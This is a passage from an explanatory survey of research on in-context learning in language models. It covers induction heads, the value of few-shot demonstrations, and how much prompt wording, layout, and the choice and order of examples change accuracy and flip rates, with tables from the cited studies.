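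The failure on unseen concepts seems to conflict with large models' success on "foo" and "bar", but whether it does depends on what counts as a concept. Pretraining text is full of lists, tables and glossaries that follow their own rules, so a large model may have learned a general concept such as "continue with whatever rule the lines above follow". Selecting that concept would be task recognition, but it would let the model apply a rule it had never seen. Pan and colleagues wrote that what they called task learning might partly be an advanced form of task recognition.

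### Copying patterns with induction heads

A second account starts from attention heads, components of transformer networks such as GPT-3. They let the model use information from earlier tokens while it processes the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head makes B more probable.

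Take the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". It takes two heads, in different layers, to predict "sat":

1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of "sat" now also records that "cat" came just before.
2. At the final "cat", the induction head looks for earlier positions that record "cat" as the token before them. It finds "sat".
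3. The induction head copies "sat" forward and raises its probability as the next token.

Once the model has produced "sat", the same steps make "on" more probable, and so on to the end of the sentence. This can work even if the words never appeared together in pretraining. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by testing attention heads on repeated sequences of random tokens.

Literal copying would not be enough to classify reviews. In the film-review prompt, "Sentiment:" appears once before "Negative" and once before "Positive", so a head that matched only the last few tokens would make both labels more likely. Olsson and colleagues suggest that some heads match approximately, so the current token need only resemble the earlier one. Such a head could connect "Amazing" with "Beautiful film" and copy "Positive". This would be a simple form of task learning, since the answer comes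 from a pairing in the prompt.

Olsson and colleagues tracked 34 transformers through training. Early on, each model with more than one layer went through a short period in which induction heads formed and the model suddenly became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. When changes to the network's design shifted when the heads formed, the improvement shifted too. In small models, switching off the induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was mostly correlational. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which is a broader measure than few-shot accuracy.

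Later work also suggests that these heads are important, especially in smaller models. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion weights did no better than guessing on an artificial pattern task without their induction heads. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. A model with 3 billion weights got much worse without its induction heads but still beat guessing, so it must have had another way to do part of the task.

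That other way may involve function-vector heads, which carry an internal summary of the task, such as "give the opposite". *When Context Sticks* (Rød, Streit and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 comparison in which Yin and Steinhardt found that few-shot performance in larger models depends mainly on function-vector heads. These heads may develop from induction heads during training.

Task recognition and task learning may also compete as a model develops. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) measured both abilities during pretraining in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* and found that the stronger the competition between them, the worse the model was at in-context learning. They also combined two small models using a method that adapts to the two abilities, and the pair outperformed a single model with more than twice as many weights.

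### Do demonstrations still help strong models?

Recent models gain little from examples on familiar tasks. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared eight worked examples with a plain instruction to reason step by step. The tests used two standard sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school-level) and the harder MATH.

After Cheng and colleagues corrected an error in scoring, the prompt without examples usually did as well as the prompt with examples, or better. Common scoring programs took the last number in the output as the answer, but models given no examples often put their answer inside a box command, as instructed. This had made the examples seem to help. Cheng and colleagues also tried several published methods for choosing examples, and the occasional gains were around 0.2 points.

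Before the correction, even examples with the question and the solution blanked out still helped, as long as they kept the phrase "So the answer is". The models were mainly picking up how to present an answer, which is the most basic form of task recognition. Replacing half of the tokens in the examples with "XXX" hardly affected Qwen2.5-72B, Alibaba's open model. Examples with solutions written by stronger models helped somewhat more, but rarely enough to beat the instruction alone.

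Worked examples did help older and weaker models. Llama 2 with 7 billion weights and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion improved significantly, presumably because they couldn't produce the steps reliably without examples.

The results differ when a task is unfamiliar. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) arranged everyday words in a grid, one per cell, without showing the model the grid. The model was given a long list of words made by walking from cell to neighbouring cell, and had to infer the grid from the list. It was then given word pairs that followed a rule, such as "move two cells along", and had to apply the rule to a new word.

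Open models scored only about 40% on a 4-by-4 grid and did worse on most other layouts. But their internal representations reflected the shape of the grid, and some models scored above 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates. The models could represent the grid and learn the rule, but they could not reliably use the two together.

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, found that solved puzzles help to close this gap. Each demonstration was a complete puzzle with its own walk, word pairs and answer. The words, all names of fruit, were in different cells each time, so the model could not copy an answer from an earlier puzzle. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80% after 32 demonstrations, even with its step-by-step reasoning turned off.

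Matsutani and colleagues found that much of this gain comes from eliminating wrong answers. In a 4-by-4 puzzle, the six word pairs and the query use 13 of the 16 fruits, and none of those can be the answer. A model that rules them out and guesses among the remaining three will be right a third of the time. They also found that demonstrations made models much more likely to choose one of those three.

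Elimination does not explain all of the models' accuracy. With demonstrations, models also picked the right fruit from the three more often than chance. When the researchers shuffled the walk in the query, which destroys the map but leaves elimination possible, the accuracy of GPT-6.1-Terra and two other commercial models fell clearly. The accuracy of small open models from the Qwen3 family barely changed, which suggests that they relied mostly on elimination.

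For the Qwen3 models, Matsutani and colleagues also replaced the answers in the demonstrations with random fruits, much as Min and colleagues had done with labels. This time accuracy dropped substantially, because the models had no habit from pretraining to rely on and needed the answers in the prompt. That favours task learning, although the models carry over a method for solving the puzzles, since each puzzle has a new map. Measurements inside the Qwen3 models are consistent with this. The models represented the grid about equally well with or without demonstrations, but disrupting that representation harmed their answers more when demonstrations were present.

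Earlier demonstrations in a prompt can also interfere with learning from later ones. Rød and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the output of linear and quadratic functions from examples. They then gave the models a run of linear examples followed by a run of quadratic ones, and asked for a quadratic prediction. More linear examples generally led to larger errors. Additional quadratic examples reduced the errors, but each one helped less than the last.

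The inputs and format stayed the same throughout, so only the relation between inputs and outputs could reveal the switch. The interference therefore shows that the models were using that relation, as task learning requires. Rød and colleagues do not extend their figures to large commercial models, but they describe a similar effect in Vicuna, a chatbot with 13 billion weights that Coleman and colleagues tested in 2023. Vicuna answered every question correctly when each short story had its own prompt, but only about 75% of them when eight stories shared one. Deleting the older stories prevented the decline, but summarising them did not.

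## How much do wording and layout change the result?

If a small model uses demonstrations mainly to recognise a task, any prompt format that makes the task clear should work about equally well. Zhao and colleagues tested this on SST-2, a set of film reviews, using the GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion weights, their usual format and 14 others they wrote by hand. Some are written as a question and answer, in one a friend asks whether the film deserves 0 or 5 stars, and one imitates a web page about a film's critical reception. Others change little except the label words. Here are two of the fifteen formats, filled in with the same reviews.

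| | Form with field names | Running sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Review: This movie is amazing! Answer: Positive | This movie is amazing! My overall feeling was that the movie was good |
| Query | Review: Horrific movie, don't see it. Answer: | Horrific movie, don't see it. My overall feeling was that the movie was |
| Label words | Positive, Negative | good, bad |

Both formats give the model the same information. The first uses field names to mark the review and the answer. The second makes the label the last word of an ordinary sentence, where "terrible" or "boring" would fit just as well as "bad".

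Zhao and colleagues compared fifteen formats with the same demonstrations in the same order, and repeated the comparison with other sets of four demonstrations. Some formats did better than others on average, but with every format, accuracy varied widely from one set of demonstrations to the next. The experiment can't show which features of a format helped, because most of the formats differ in several ways at once. It also covers only one task.

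### Changes that carry no meaning

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the layout of prompts. They changed capitalization, spaces, line breaks, list numbering and the separators between a field name and its text, and kept the words, the demonstrations and their order fixed. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they drew 10 formats at random and calculated the spread, which is the accuracy of the best format minus that of the worst.

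The median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, for Meta's LLaMA-2 model with 13 billion weights. A single edit to the prompt sometimes caused a large change. Each row below comes from a different task, and Sclar and colleagues picked these examples because the effects were large.

| Edit | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the colons after "passage" and "answer" | 4.3% | 82.6% |
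| Remove the space after a double colon | 41.8% | 61.6% |
| Put "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" in lower case | 61.4% | 71.4% |
| Put "Passage" and "Answer" in capitals | 37.2% | 44.1% |

The task in the first row asks which of four kinds of stereotype a passage contains, so random guessing would score about 25%. A score of 4.3% means the colons pushed the model towards particular wrong answers. Most edits changed accuracy far less. When Sclar and colleagues compared the probabilities of the possible answers, 11% of single edits changed accuracy by 5 points or more.

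The spread is the gap between the best and worst results, so it depends on how many formats one tries. Going from 10 formats to 20 would widen it by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. In a search over 320 formats, the median spread was 17.1 points for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and 6.4 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5, although GPT-3.5 had to be scored by matching its text.

No format was best for every model. Sclar and colleagues tested whether accuracy rose or fell steadily across three formats, each one edit away from the last. It did in about a third of cases, which is what randomly ordering the three scores would give. So an edit that improves a template gives little reason to expect the next one to help.

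### Scoring a model over many prompts

One template may suit one model and not another, so Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, proposed scoring each model over many wordings of the same instruction. They had GPT-3.5 write the paraphrases and checked them by hand, which left roughly 175 to 240 per task on two of their three benchmarks. They tested 20 models on 39 tasks.

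They suggested three scores. The maximum is the accuracy with the best wording, which matters to a developer who will settle on one template. The average over all wordings is more useful for comparing models in general. The third score combines the two:

combined score = maximum × (1 − (maximum − average))

On a task about rhyming words, the open models Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for the highest maximum, at 74%, but averaged only 17% and 15% across wordings. The combined score multiplies the maximum by one minus the gap between the maximum and the average. Falcon's is 0.74 × (1 − 0.57), or about 0.32, and Vicuna's is about 0.30. A benchmark that happened to use a good wording would have made both models look far more dependable than they were.

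Mizrahi and colleagues tried each wording on only 100 questions, so the best of 240 wordings will lead partly by luck. They advise confirming its score on new questions.

The same edit could also help one model and hurt a closely related one. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" in "Write a word that excludes the letter" raised the accuracy of Google's Flan-T5-XL from 19% to 81% but lowered that of the smaller Flan-T5-large from 54% to 12%. In a smaller test, OpenAI's davinci, a GPT-3 base model, scored on average 21 points higher with the benchmark's own instructions than with the paraphrases. Brown and colleagues' hand-written prompts may also have given GPT-3 higher scores than paraphrases would have.

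### Sensitivity in newer models

A change of prompt affects accuracy only when it switches an answer between right and wrong. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a new template changes the way the model uses the question, even when the answer stays the same.

They mask words of a question and its answer options in every combination and record the log-odds of the correct answer, against all other tokens, each time. From these figures they calculate interactions, the effects that words have jointly. For two words, the interaction is:

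score with both words − score with only the first − score with only the second + score with neither

In "He is a green hand", for example, "green" and "hand" together mean "beginner", which neither word means alone.

Qin and colleagues then change the letter case or separators in the template and recalculate the interactions. For each sizeable interaction, they divide the change by the average size of the two values. In one example, an interaction went from 0.6242 to 0.6076, which gives 0.0166 / 0.6159, or about 0.03. Another went from 0.5175 to −0.0594, which gives 0.5769 / 0.2885, or 2.0, the highest possible. The sensitivity score is the average of these ratios over interactions, questions and pairs of templates.

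Scores ranged from 1.27 to 1.75 across 50 open models, so even the steadiest model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored high on the scale. In the examples that Qin and colleagues plotted, 60% to 80% of the sizeable interactions reversed or changed greatly in size even when two templates produced the same answer. The score therefore reflects many internal changes that don't affect the output. It is still informative about behaviour, because models with lower scores also gave more consistent answers across templates.

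Almost every instruction-tuned model was less sensitive than its base model, and within a series, larger models were less sensitive than smaller ones. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their sub-networks, were more sensitive than ordinary ones. Adding demonstrations also reduced sensitivity, and for most models the first demonstration reduced it the most. The same patterns appeared on open-ended tasks with paraphrased and reordered instructions.

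The fall in sensitivity after one demonstration fits the GPT-3 results on WiC, where a single example was enough to fix the form of the answer. It is also consistent with Sclar and colleagues' finding that a large spread across prompt formats remained with more demonstrations, larger models and instruction tuning. They compared one demonstration with five, so their tests began after the biggest fall, and sensitivity can still be high after it has fallen.

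Commercial models are also sensitive to wording and layout. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in standard benchmarks without changing the correct answers. For each type of alteration, the table gives the largest loss of accuracy, in points, that any alteration of that type caused, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks with no demonstrations. Padding means extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt.

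| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Padding | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | 7.1 | 10.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 8.5 | 16.5 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 9.3 | 7.2 | 1.2 |

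Larger models generally lost less, but size helped little against typos, where giving Qwen3 eight times as many weights reduced the loss by less than 2 points. The benefit of size also wasn't consistent, since padding hurt the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 more than the 4-billion-weight one. Paraphrases did little harm to any model except GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues point out that a language model wrote the paraphrases, which may have made the questions tidier and easier to read.

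They also separate the difficulty of a question from sensitivity to its form. Suppose a model gets half the answers right under every version of a test. If it always answers the same questions correctly, all of the variation comes from difficulty, but if it answers every question correctly in half of the versions, all of it comes from the form of the prompt. Form accounted for roughly half of the variation in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the two commercial models. These shares are upper limits, because each test ran once and any randomness in a model's output counts as sensitivity.

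Reasoning step by step before answering helped only a little. Under the most damaging word-level changes, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 2.79 points without it and 2.38 with it.

### Why a harmless change can alter the answer

One explanation for this variation is the scoring method. An instruction-tuned model may answer correctly in a form that the scoring program isn't designed to handle, and a new template can change that form. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested this with 12 templates. When they compared the probabilities of the answer options on ARC, a school science test, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged the written answers, the standard deviation was half a point.

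That is strong evidence about average accuracy, but individual answers were less stable. Human annotators checked the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks. For 73% of the questions, the answer was right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. For the other 27%, whether the model was right depended on the template. This share was 48% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

Scoring can't fully explain the results of the other studies either. Sclar and colleagues found that 24% of single edits moved accuracy by at least 5 points when answers were scored by matching the model's text, and 11% still did when they were scored by comparing probabilities. Romanou and colleagues graded the answers that models wrote out and still found losses. The scoring explanation is even weaker for GPT-3, because the demonstrations showed the model which label words to produce.

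Overall accuracy can stay similar across templates even when answers to individual questions change, because templates can fail on different questions. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis, measures this by comparing two gaps. The first is the gap between the best and worst template for each question, averaged over questions. The second is the gap between the overall accuracies of the best and worst templates. If one template were best on every question and another worst, the two gaps would be equal. On average, 54% of the first gap came from particular pairings of template and question, and on ANLI and WiC more than 70% did. Random changes in answers would also add to this share, so some of it may not reflect a systematic match between a template and a question.

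*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) looks for the cause inside the network. It defines sensitivity as the change in the log-probability of the correct next token between two prompts with the same meaning. For small differences, this change is at most the distance between the network's internal states for the two prompts, multiplied by how steeply the log-probability responds to those states. In a Llama model with 3 billion weights, the distance grew from near 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. Typos produced the largest distances, followed by spacing and punctuation errors, then paraphrases. Liu and Chu's explanation is that a typo breaks a word into unfamiliar tokens, while a paraphrase leaves most of the prompt's tokens intact.

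*Fragile Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion weights. When a harmless edit to the prompt changed the answer, the model's intermediate predictions for the original and edited prompts diverged at earlier layers than when the answer stayed the same.

The drift is real, but it explains less than it seems to, because a large upper limit on the change in output allows a large change without requiring one. Liu and Chu also reduced sensitivity by forcing the internal states to match at a chosen layer. This would probably work whatever had caused the drift, because the later layers would then receive more similar inputs.

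Liu and Chu also found that, in nine of their eleven models, the template explained more of the variation in the next token's raw score than the question did. But a template can change these scores without changing the answer, by raising the scores of all the options equally.

Sensitivity to wording may also come from training. Sadrieh fine-tuned models on several phrasings of each instruction and found that, for 57% of the weights, at least two phrasings produced updates in opposite directions. Ordinary training averages these updates, which cancels about a fifth of their size. Averaging only the updates that agreed with the dominant direction nearly halved the variation per question in fully fine-tuned models, with little loss of accuracy. This is better evidence than the growth of a distance across layers, because the experiment changed the suspected cause and sensitivity fell. The conflicting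 updates may also help explain why instruction tuning reduces sensitivity without removing it.

A bias towards one label could produce many of the same symptoms. Suppose that half of a set of reviews are positive. One template is biased towards "Positive", so the model gets every positive review right but only half of the negative ones. Another is equally biased towards "Negative". Both templates score 75%, but the model's answers differ on half of the reviews. Average accuracy would therefore show no sensitivity to the template. Sadrieh's measure would attribute all the variation to pairings of template and question, although each template just shifts every answer towards one label.

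## How much do the choice and order of examples change the result?

Zhao and colleagues gave the GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion weights a prompt with two film reviews as demonstrations, one negative and one positive. The model classified 88.5% of the test reviews correctly when the negative review came first, but only 51.3%, about the same as guessing, when the positive one did. The two prompts differed only in the order of the reviews.

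### Every order of four examples

Four demonstrations can be arranged in 24 orders. Zhao and colleagues drew ten random sets of four film reviews and tested the same model with every order of each set, for 240 prompts in all. Changing the order could raise accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. They concluded that order can matter as much as the choice of examples, or more.

Those two figures are extremes, and a user who writes a single prompt will probably get a result between them. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically fall from their average, better describes the usual case. For each of several tasks, Zhao and colleagues drew five random sets of demonstrations and put each set in an arbitrary order, so the variation comes from both the choice and the order of examples. The table gives average accuracy with four demonstrations, followed by the standard deviation in points.

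| Task | 2.7 billion weights | 175 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 59.1 ± 10.2 | 93.6 ± 3.3 |
| DBPedia (14 topics) | 61.0 ± 12.8 | 84.6 ± 5.8 |
| TREC (types of question) | 25.8 ± 11.5 | 60.2 ± 7.6 |
| AG News (news topics) | 43.3 ± 8.3 | 61.0 ± 10.9 |
| CB (does a statement follow?) | 43.5 ± 11.9 | 45.2 ± 19.4 |
| RTE (does a statement follow?) | 44.0 ± 1.4 | 58.7 ± 11.9 |

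The larger model was steadier on the first three tasks and less steady on the other three. The smaller model's score on RTE, which has two possible answers, was steady because the model did no better than guessing with any set of examples.

Adding demonstrations did not reliably help. For some tasks, accuracy still varied widely with 16 demonstrations, and a single demonstration could be worse than none. On DBPedia, the small model's average accuracy fell from 36.0% with no demonstrations to 25.9% with one.

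Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, ran similar tests on GPT-3 and on four sizes of its predecessor, GPT-2. They tried all 24 orders of one set of four film reviews, two positive and two negative. Some orders gave more than 85% accuracy and others about 50%. By comparison, when a model is fine-tuned several times from different random starting points, the standard deviation in accuracy is typically less than one percentage point.

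Lu and colleagues then extended the test to eleven tasks, using five sets of examples in 24 orders for most models. On film reviews, the standard deviation of accuracy was 10.7 points for the version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion weights and 0.6 for the version with 175 billion. But on Subj, which asks whether a sentence is subjective or objective, the larger model's accuracy varied more, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points against 2.9, because the small model was only guessing and the large one had partly mastered the task. Accuracy seems to vary most on tasks a model can do, but not easily. The figures for the largest model are rough because cost limited its tests to two sets of examples in 12 orders.

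The two teams also got different results on CB with four demonstrations, where the largest GPT-3 averaged 45.2% in Zhao and colleagues' tests and 75.1% in Lu and colleagues'. The teams used different sets of demonstrations and probably different prompt formats, and each tested only a few sets. Either figure alone would give a misleading idea of what GPT-3 could do.

### Good orders do not carry over to other models

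Lu and colleagues found that an order that works well on one model can work badly on another. One order gave 88.7% accuracy on the GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion weights but 51.6% on the version with 0.8 billion. A developer therefore cannot count on finding a good order with a cheap model and reusing it with an expensive one.

They also ranked the 24 orders by accuracy for each model and compared the rankings. The rank correlation between the 2.7-billion-parameter and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 was 0.05, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

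This figure is weaker evidence than it looks. On film reviews, the largest model did about equally well with every order: the standard deviation was 0.6 percentage points, or one or two of the 256 test reviews. Its ranking of the orders was therefore probably mostly luck, so there is little reason to expect it to match another model's ranking. The drop from 88.7% to 51.6% is better evidence because both of those models were sensitive to order.

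Lu and colleagues also checked whether any label pattern, such as two negative examples followed by two positive ones, worked well across models. Two examples of each class can form six such patterns, and none did. Adding examples to GPT-2 prompts raised accuracy, but the differences between orders stayed large and sometimes grew.

### Is the choice or the order more important?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of example choice and order separately in *Order Matters*. For each task, they drew ten sets of demonstrations and tested each set in the same ten orders, which gave 100 accuracy scores. To make the orders comparable across sets, they sorted each set by label and then alphabetically, and applied the same ten rearrangements to each sorted list.

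The grid below is a smaller version with invented scores.

| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 80 | 84 | 82 |
| Set B | 76 | 80 | 78 |
| Set C | 84 | 88 | 86 |

Order sensitivity is the standard deviation along each row, averaged over the rows. Each row here has one score 2 points below the row's average, one equal to it and one 2 points above it, so order sensitivity is 2 points. Selection sensitivity is the standard deviation down each column, averaged over the columns. It is 4 points, so in this example the choice of demonstrations matters twice as much as their order.

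Li and colleagues measured both effects in 15 models, from 0.5 billion to 27 billion weights plus OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, using 8 to 28 examples. Average selection sensitivity was 2.25 percentage points of accuracy, and average order sensitivity was 1.97 points. Choosing new examples changed accuracy only about 14% more than reordering the old ones.

A standard deviation of 2 points is much smaller than the GPT-3 results would suggest, but it is also smaller than the gap between the best and worst orders. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten orders will beat the worst by about three standard deviations on average, or 6 points here. Sclar and colleagues found a similar median gap, 7.5 points, among ten prompt formats.

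The effect of order was sometimes much larger than average. The standard deviation across orders was below 2.5 points in about four-fifths of the combinations of model and task, but on DBPedia it was 6.1 points for GPT-5 nano and 8.8 for Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. GPT-5 nano was more sensitive to order than to choice, with a ratio of 0.85, while Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion weights was more sensitive to choice, with a ratio of 1.67. The choice of examples mattered more on tasks where the model wrote out an answer, such as school mathematics, than on classification.

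The design may also make order look more important than it is in classification. Li and colleagues sorted every set by label before rearranging it, so all ten sets should have the same sequence of labels in any given order. Changing the set changes only the texts, while changing the order changes both the positions of the texts and the sequence of labels. In everyday use, new examples often come with a new sequence of labels, so the effect of choosing them could be larger than the selection figure.

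Choice matters most when there is only one example. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, found that whether one example worked better than none depended heavily on which example they used. They also found that advice on how many examples to include did not always hold when the examples or their order changed.

### How many answers change?

As with prompt formats, accuracy can stay nearly the same while many individual answers change. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and reordering the demonstrations makes 10 correct answers wrong, corrects 8 wrong ones and replaces 5 wrong answers with different wrong ones. Accuracy falls by only 2 points, but 23 answers have changed.

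The prediction flip rate is the share of questions whose answer changes between prompts, here 23%. It measures consistency rather than average quality. When the prompt changes, accuracy can fall by at most the flip rate, but it may fall by much less.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, measured flip rates for ten commercial and open models. The models rated 200 film reviews on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive, after 25 demonstrations. Wang and colleagues made three separate changes to the prompt:

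- **Labels reversed.** In one version 1 meant "very negative" and 5 meant "very positive", and in the other the scale ran the opposite way. The researchers changed the demonstrations to match and converted the answers back before comparing them.
- **Demonstrations reordered.** They used the original order, a random order, and orders running from the lowest class to the highest and from the highest to the lowest.
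- **Demonstrations moved.** They put all of the demonstrations before the query, all of them after it, or half on each side.

They ran these tests at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most probable next token. The first three columns of the table give the resulting flip rates in percent. For the last two columns, they set the temperature to 0.7, where the model sometimes picks less probable tokens. They then compared reversing the labels with running the same prompt twice.

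| Model | Labels reversed | Reordered | Moved | Same prompt twice, temperature 0.7 | Labels reversed, temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 24.0 | 22.5 | 5.0 | 16.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.5 | 18.0 | 61.5 | 0.0 | 10.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5 | 18.0 | 32.5 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 19.5 | 24.5 | 20.0 | 6.0 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.0 | 10.0 | 13.5 | 4.5 | 13.0 |
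| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16.5 | 30.0 | 27.5 | 13.0 | 14.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18.0 | 30.5 | 34.0 | 16.0 | 21.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 19.5 | 33.0 | 39.4 | 6.0 | 18.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 17.0 | 12.0 | 17.5 | 13.5 | 15.5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9.5 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 7.5 | 9.5 |

The columns are not directly comparable. An answer counts as flipped if any version of the prompt changes it, so it has more chances to flip when there are more versions. There were two versions for reversed labels, three for moved demonstrations and four for reordered ones.

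Reversing the labels changed significantly more answers than rerunning the same prompt in six of the ten models. The exceptions were the two DeepSeek models, Qwen3.7-Plus and Grok 4.3. These four also generated the most hidden tokens before answering, between 156 and 512 on average, even though the researchers had turned reasoning off or down. These tokens may make their answers vary more from run to run. Wang and colleagues compared only the reversed labels with reruns, so the table does not show how much of the reordering effect is noise.

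They also report that the confidence interval of every flip rate at temperature 0 excludes zero. This adds little, because this type of interval excludes zero as soon as one answer changes.

The highest flip rate, 61.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, also needs careful interpretation. Putting the demonstrations after the query lowered that model's accuracy by 26 points, a serious loss but less than half the flip rate. The prompt may simply be confusing, because the model has to go back to an unfinished "Label:" after 25 completed examples.

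Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, found that the position of examples matters in ten open models. They tried a block of five demonstrations at different places in the user's message and the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions to a chatbot. Putting the block after the question changed more than 30% of answers in question-answering tasks without making more of them correct. Placing it at the very start usually worked best, but not for every model or task. Larger models generally changed fewer answers. When the block moved from the start of the user's message to the start of the system prompt, the Llama 3 model with 3 billion weights changed more than 20% of its answers on an inference test, while the one with 70 billion changed fewer than 10%.

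### What makes the answers less stable?

Wang and colleagues also varied one feature of the prompt at a time, testing Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, on five datasets. Their standard prompt had five demonstrations per class and used numbers as labels.

Reducing the number of classes helped the most. Merging the five classes into three raised accuracy by 25 points, and merging them into two raised it by 44. Every flip rate fell, by 16 to 49 points. Chance explains some of that drop, since two random guesses disagree 80% of the time with five labels but only 50% of the time with two. The prompts with fewer classes also had fewer demonstrations, which could have affected the results too.

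With one demonstration per class instead of the standard five, flip rates from reordering were 7 to 17 points lower and accuracy was 4.4 points higher. For this model and these tasks, accuracy was higher still with no demonstrations at all, 7.1 points above the result with five per class.

Removing the list of labels from the instruction raised the flip rate for reversed labels by 49 points. Without the list, only the demonstrations show that 1 now means "very positive". A model of this size seems to fall back on the usual meaning, in which a higher number is better. This fits Wei and colleagues' earlier finding that small models mostly ignore flipped labels.

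Replacing the numbers with words such as "positive" raised the same flip rate by 60 points but hardly changed accuracy. If the researchers reversed the words in the demonstrations as they had reversed the numbers, good reviews would have been labeled "very negative". The increase would then mainly show that the model's predictions still followed the ordinary meanings of the words, and would be weak evidence about whether words make worse labels than numbers.

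Smaller changes had less certain effects. Replacing the colon and space after each field name with a tab increased the flips between random and descending order by 16 points on average, but the standard deviation of that increase across datasets and draws was 17 points. Wang and colleagues tried several corrections, including contextual calibration, but none reliably removed the effects.

### Tests on newer models

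Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, tested 19 models, including July 2026 releases such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Each model saw four labelled portraits, two real and two AI-generated, and then judged 198 others. The researchers repeated the test five times with new example portraits.

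Across the six runs, 25.7% of answers changed at least once. Claude Fable 5 changed the fewest, 11.4%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra changed 36.7%. These rates are higher than a comparison of two prompts would give, because an answer counted as changed if it differed from the first run in any of the five later ones.

The team also reran the original prompt unchanged on four of the older models. The table shows the share of answers that changed in that rerun and the average share that changed when the prompt had different examples. Both shares come from comparing two runs at a time, so they can be compared directly.

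| Model | Same prompt rerun | Different examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 2.0% | 6.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.1% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.6% | 14.4% |

Most of the changes came from the examples for the first two models, but from randomness for the two OpenAI models, even though the temperature was 0. The rerun was 15 days after the original test, so some of the changes may reflect updates to the hosted models. Still, these changes are a reason to be careful with GPT-5.4's flip rate of 8.5% when Wang and colleagues reversed the labels. Wang and colleagues reached the model through the same online service as Kim and colleagues, who saw more changes than that on their own task without changing the prompt.

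Changing the examples also affected accuracy. GPT-5.4's score ranged from 64.0% to 82.2% across the five new sets of examples. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 92.1% but fell to 84.5% with one set, and Claude Fable 5 averaged 91.9% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. These figures slightly overstate the effect of the examples, because the test portraits also changed a little each time.

Accuracy can stay nearly constant while many individual answers change. The overall scores of two weaker models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-Flash, had a standard deviation of only 0.9 points, but 29% and 32% of their individual answers changed at least once. The errors they gained and lost nearly cancelled out, so the models would have looked reliable from their scores alone.

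On average, the order of examples does not always matter. In *TaskVICL* (2026), a Qwen vision model classified images after seeing four demonstrations similar to the query, and reordering them changed accuracy by at most 0.69 points on each of two datasets. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that shuffling twelve demonstrations did not change the average margin of the models' answers, although the models gave more attention to examples near the end. Individual answers could still have changed in both studies.

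### Prompts with many examples

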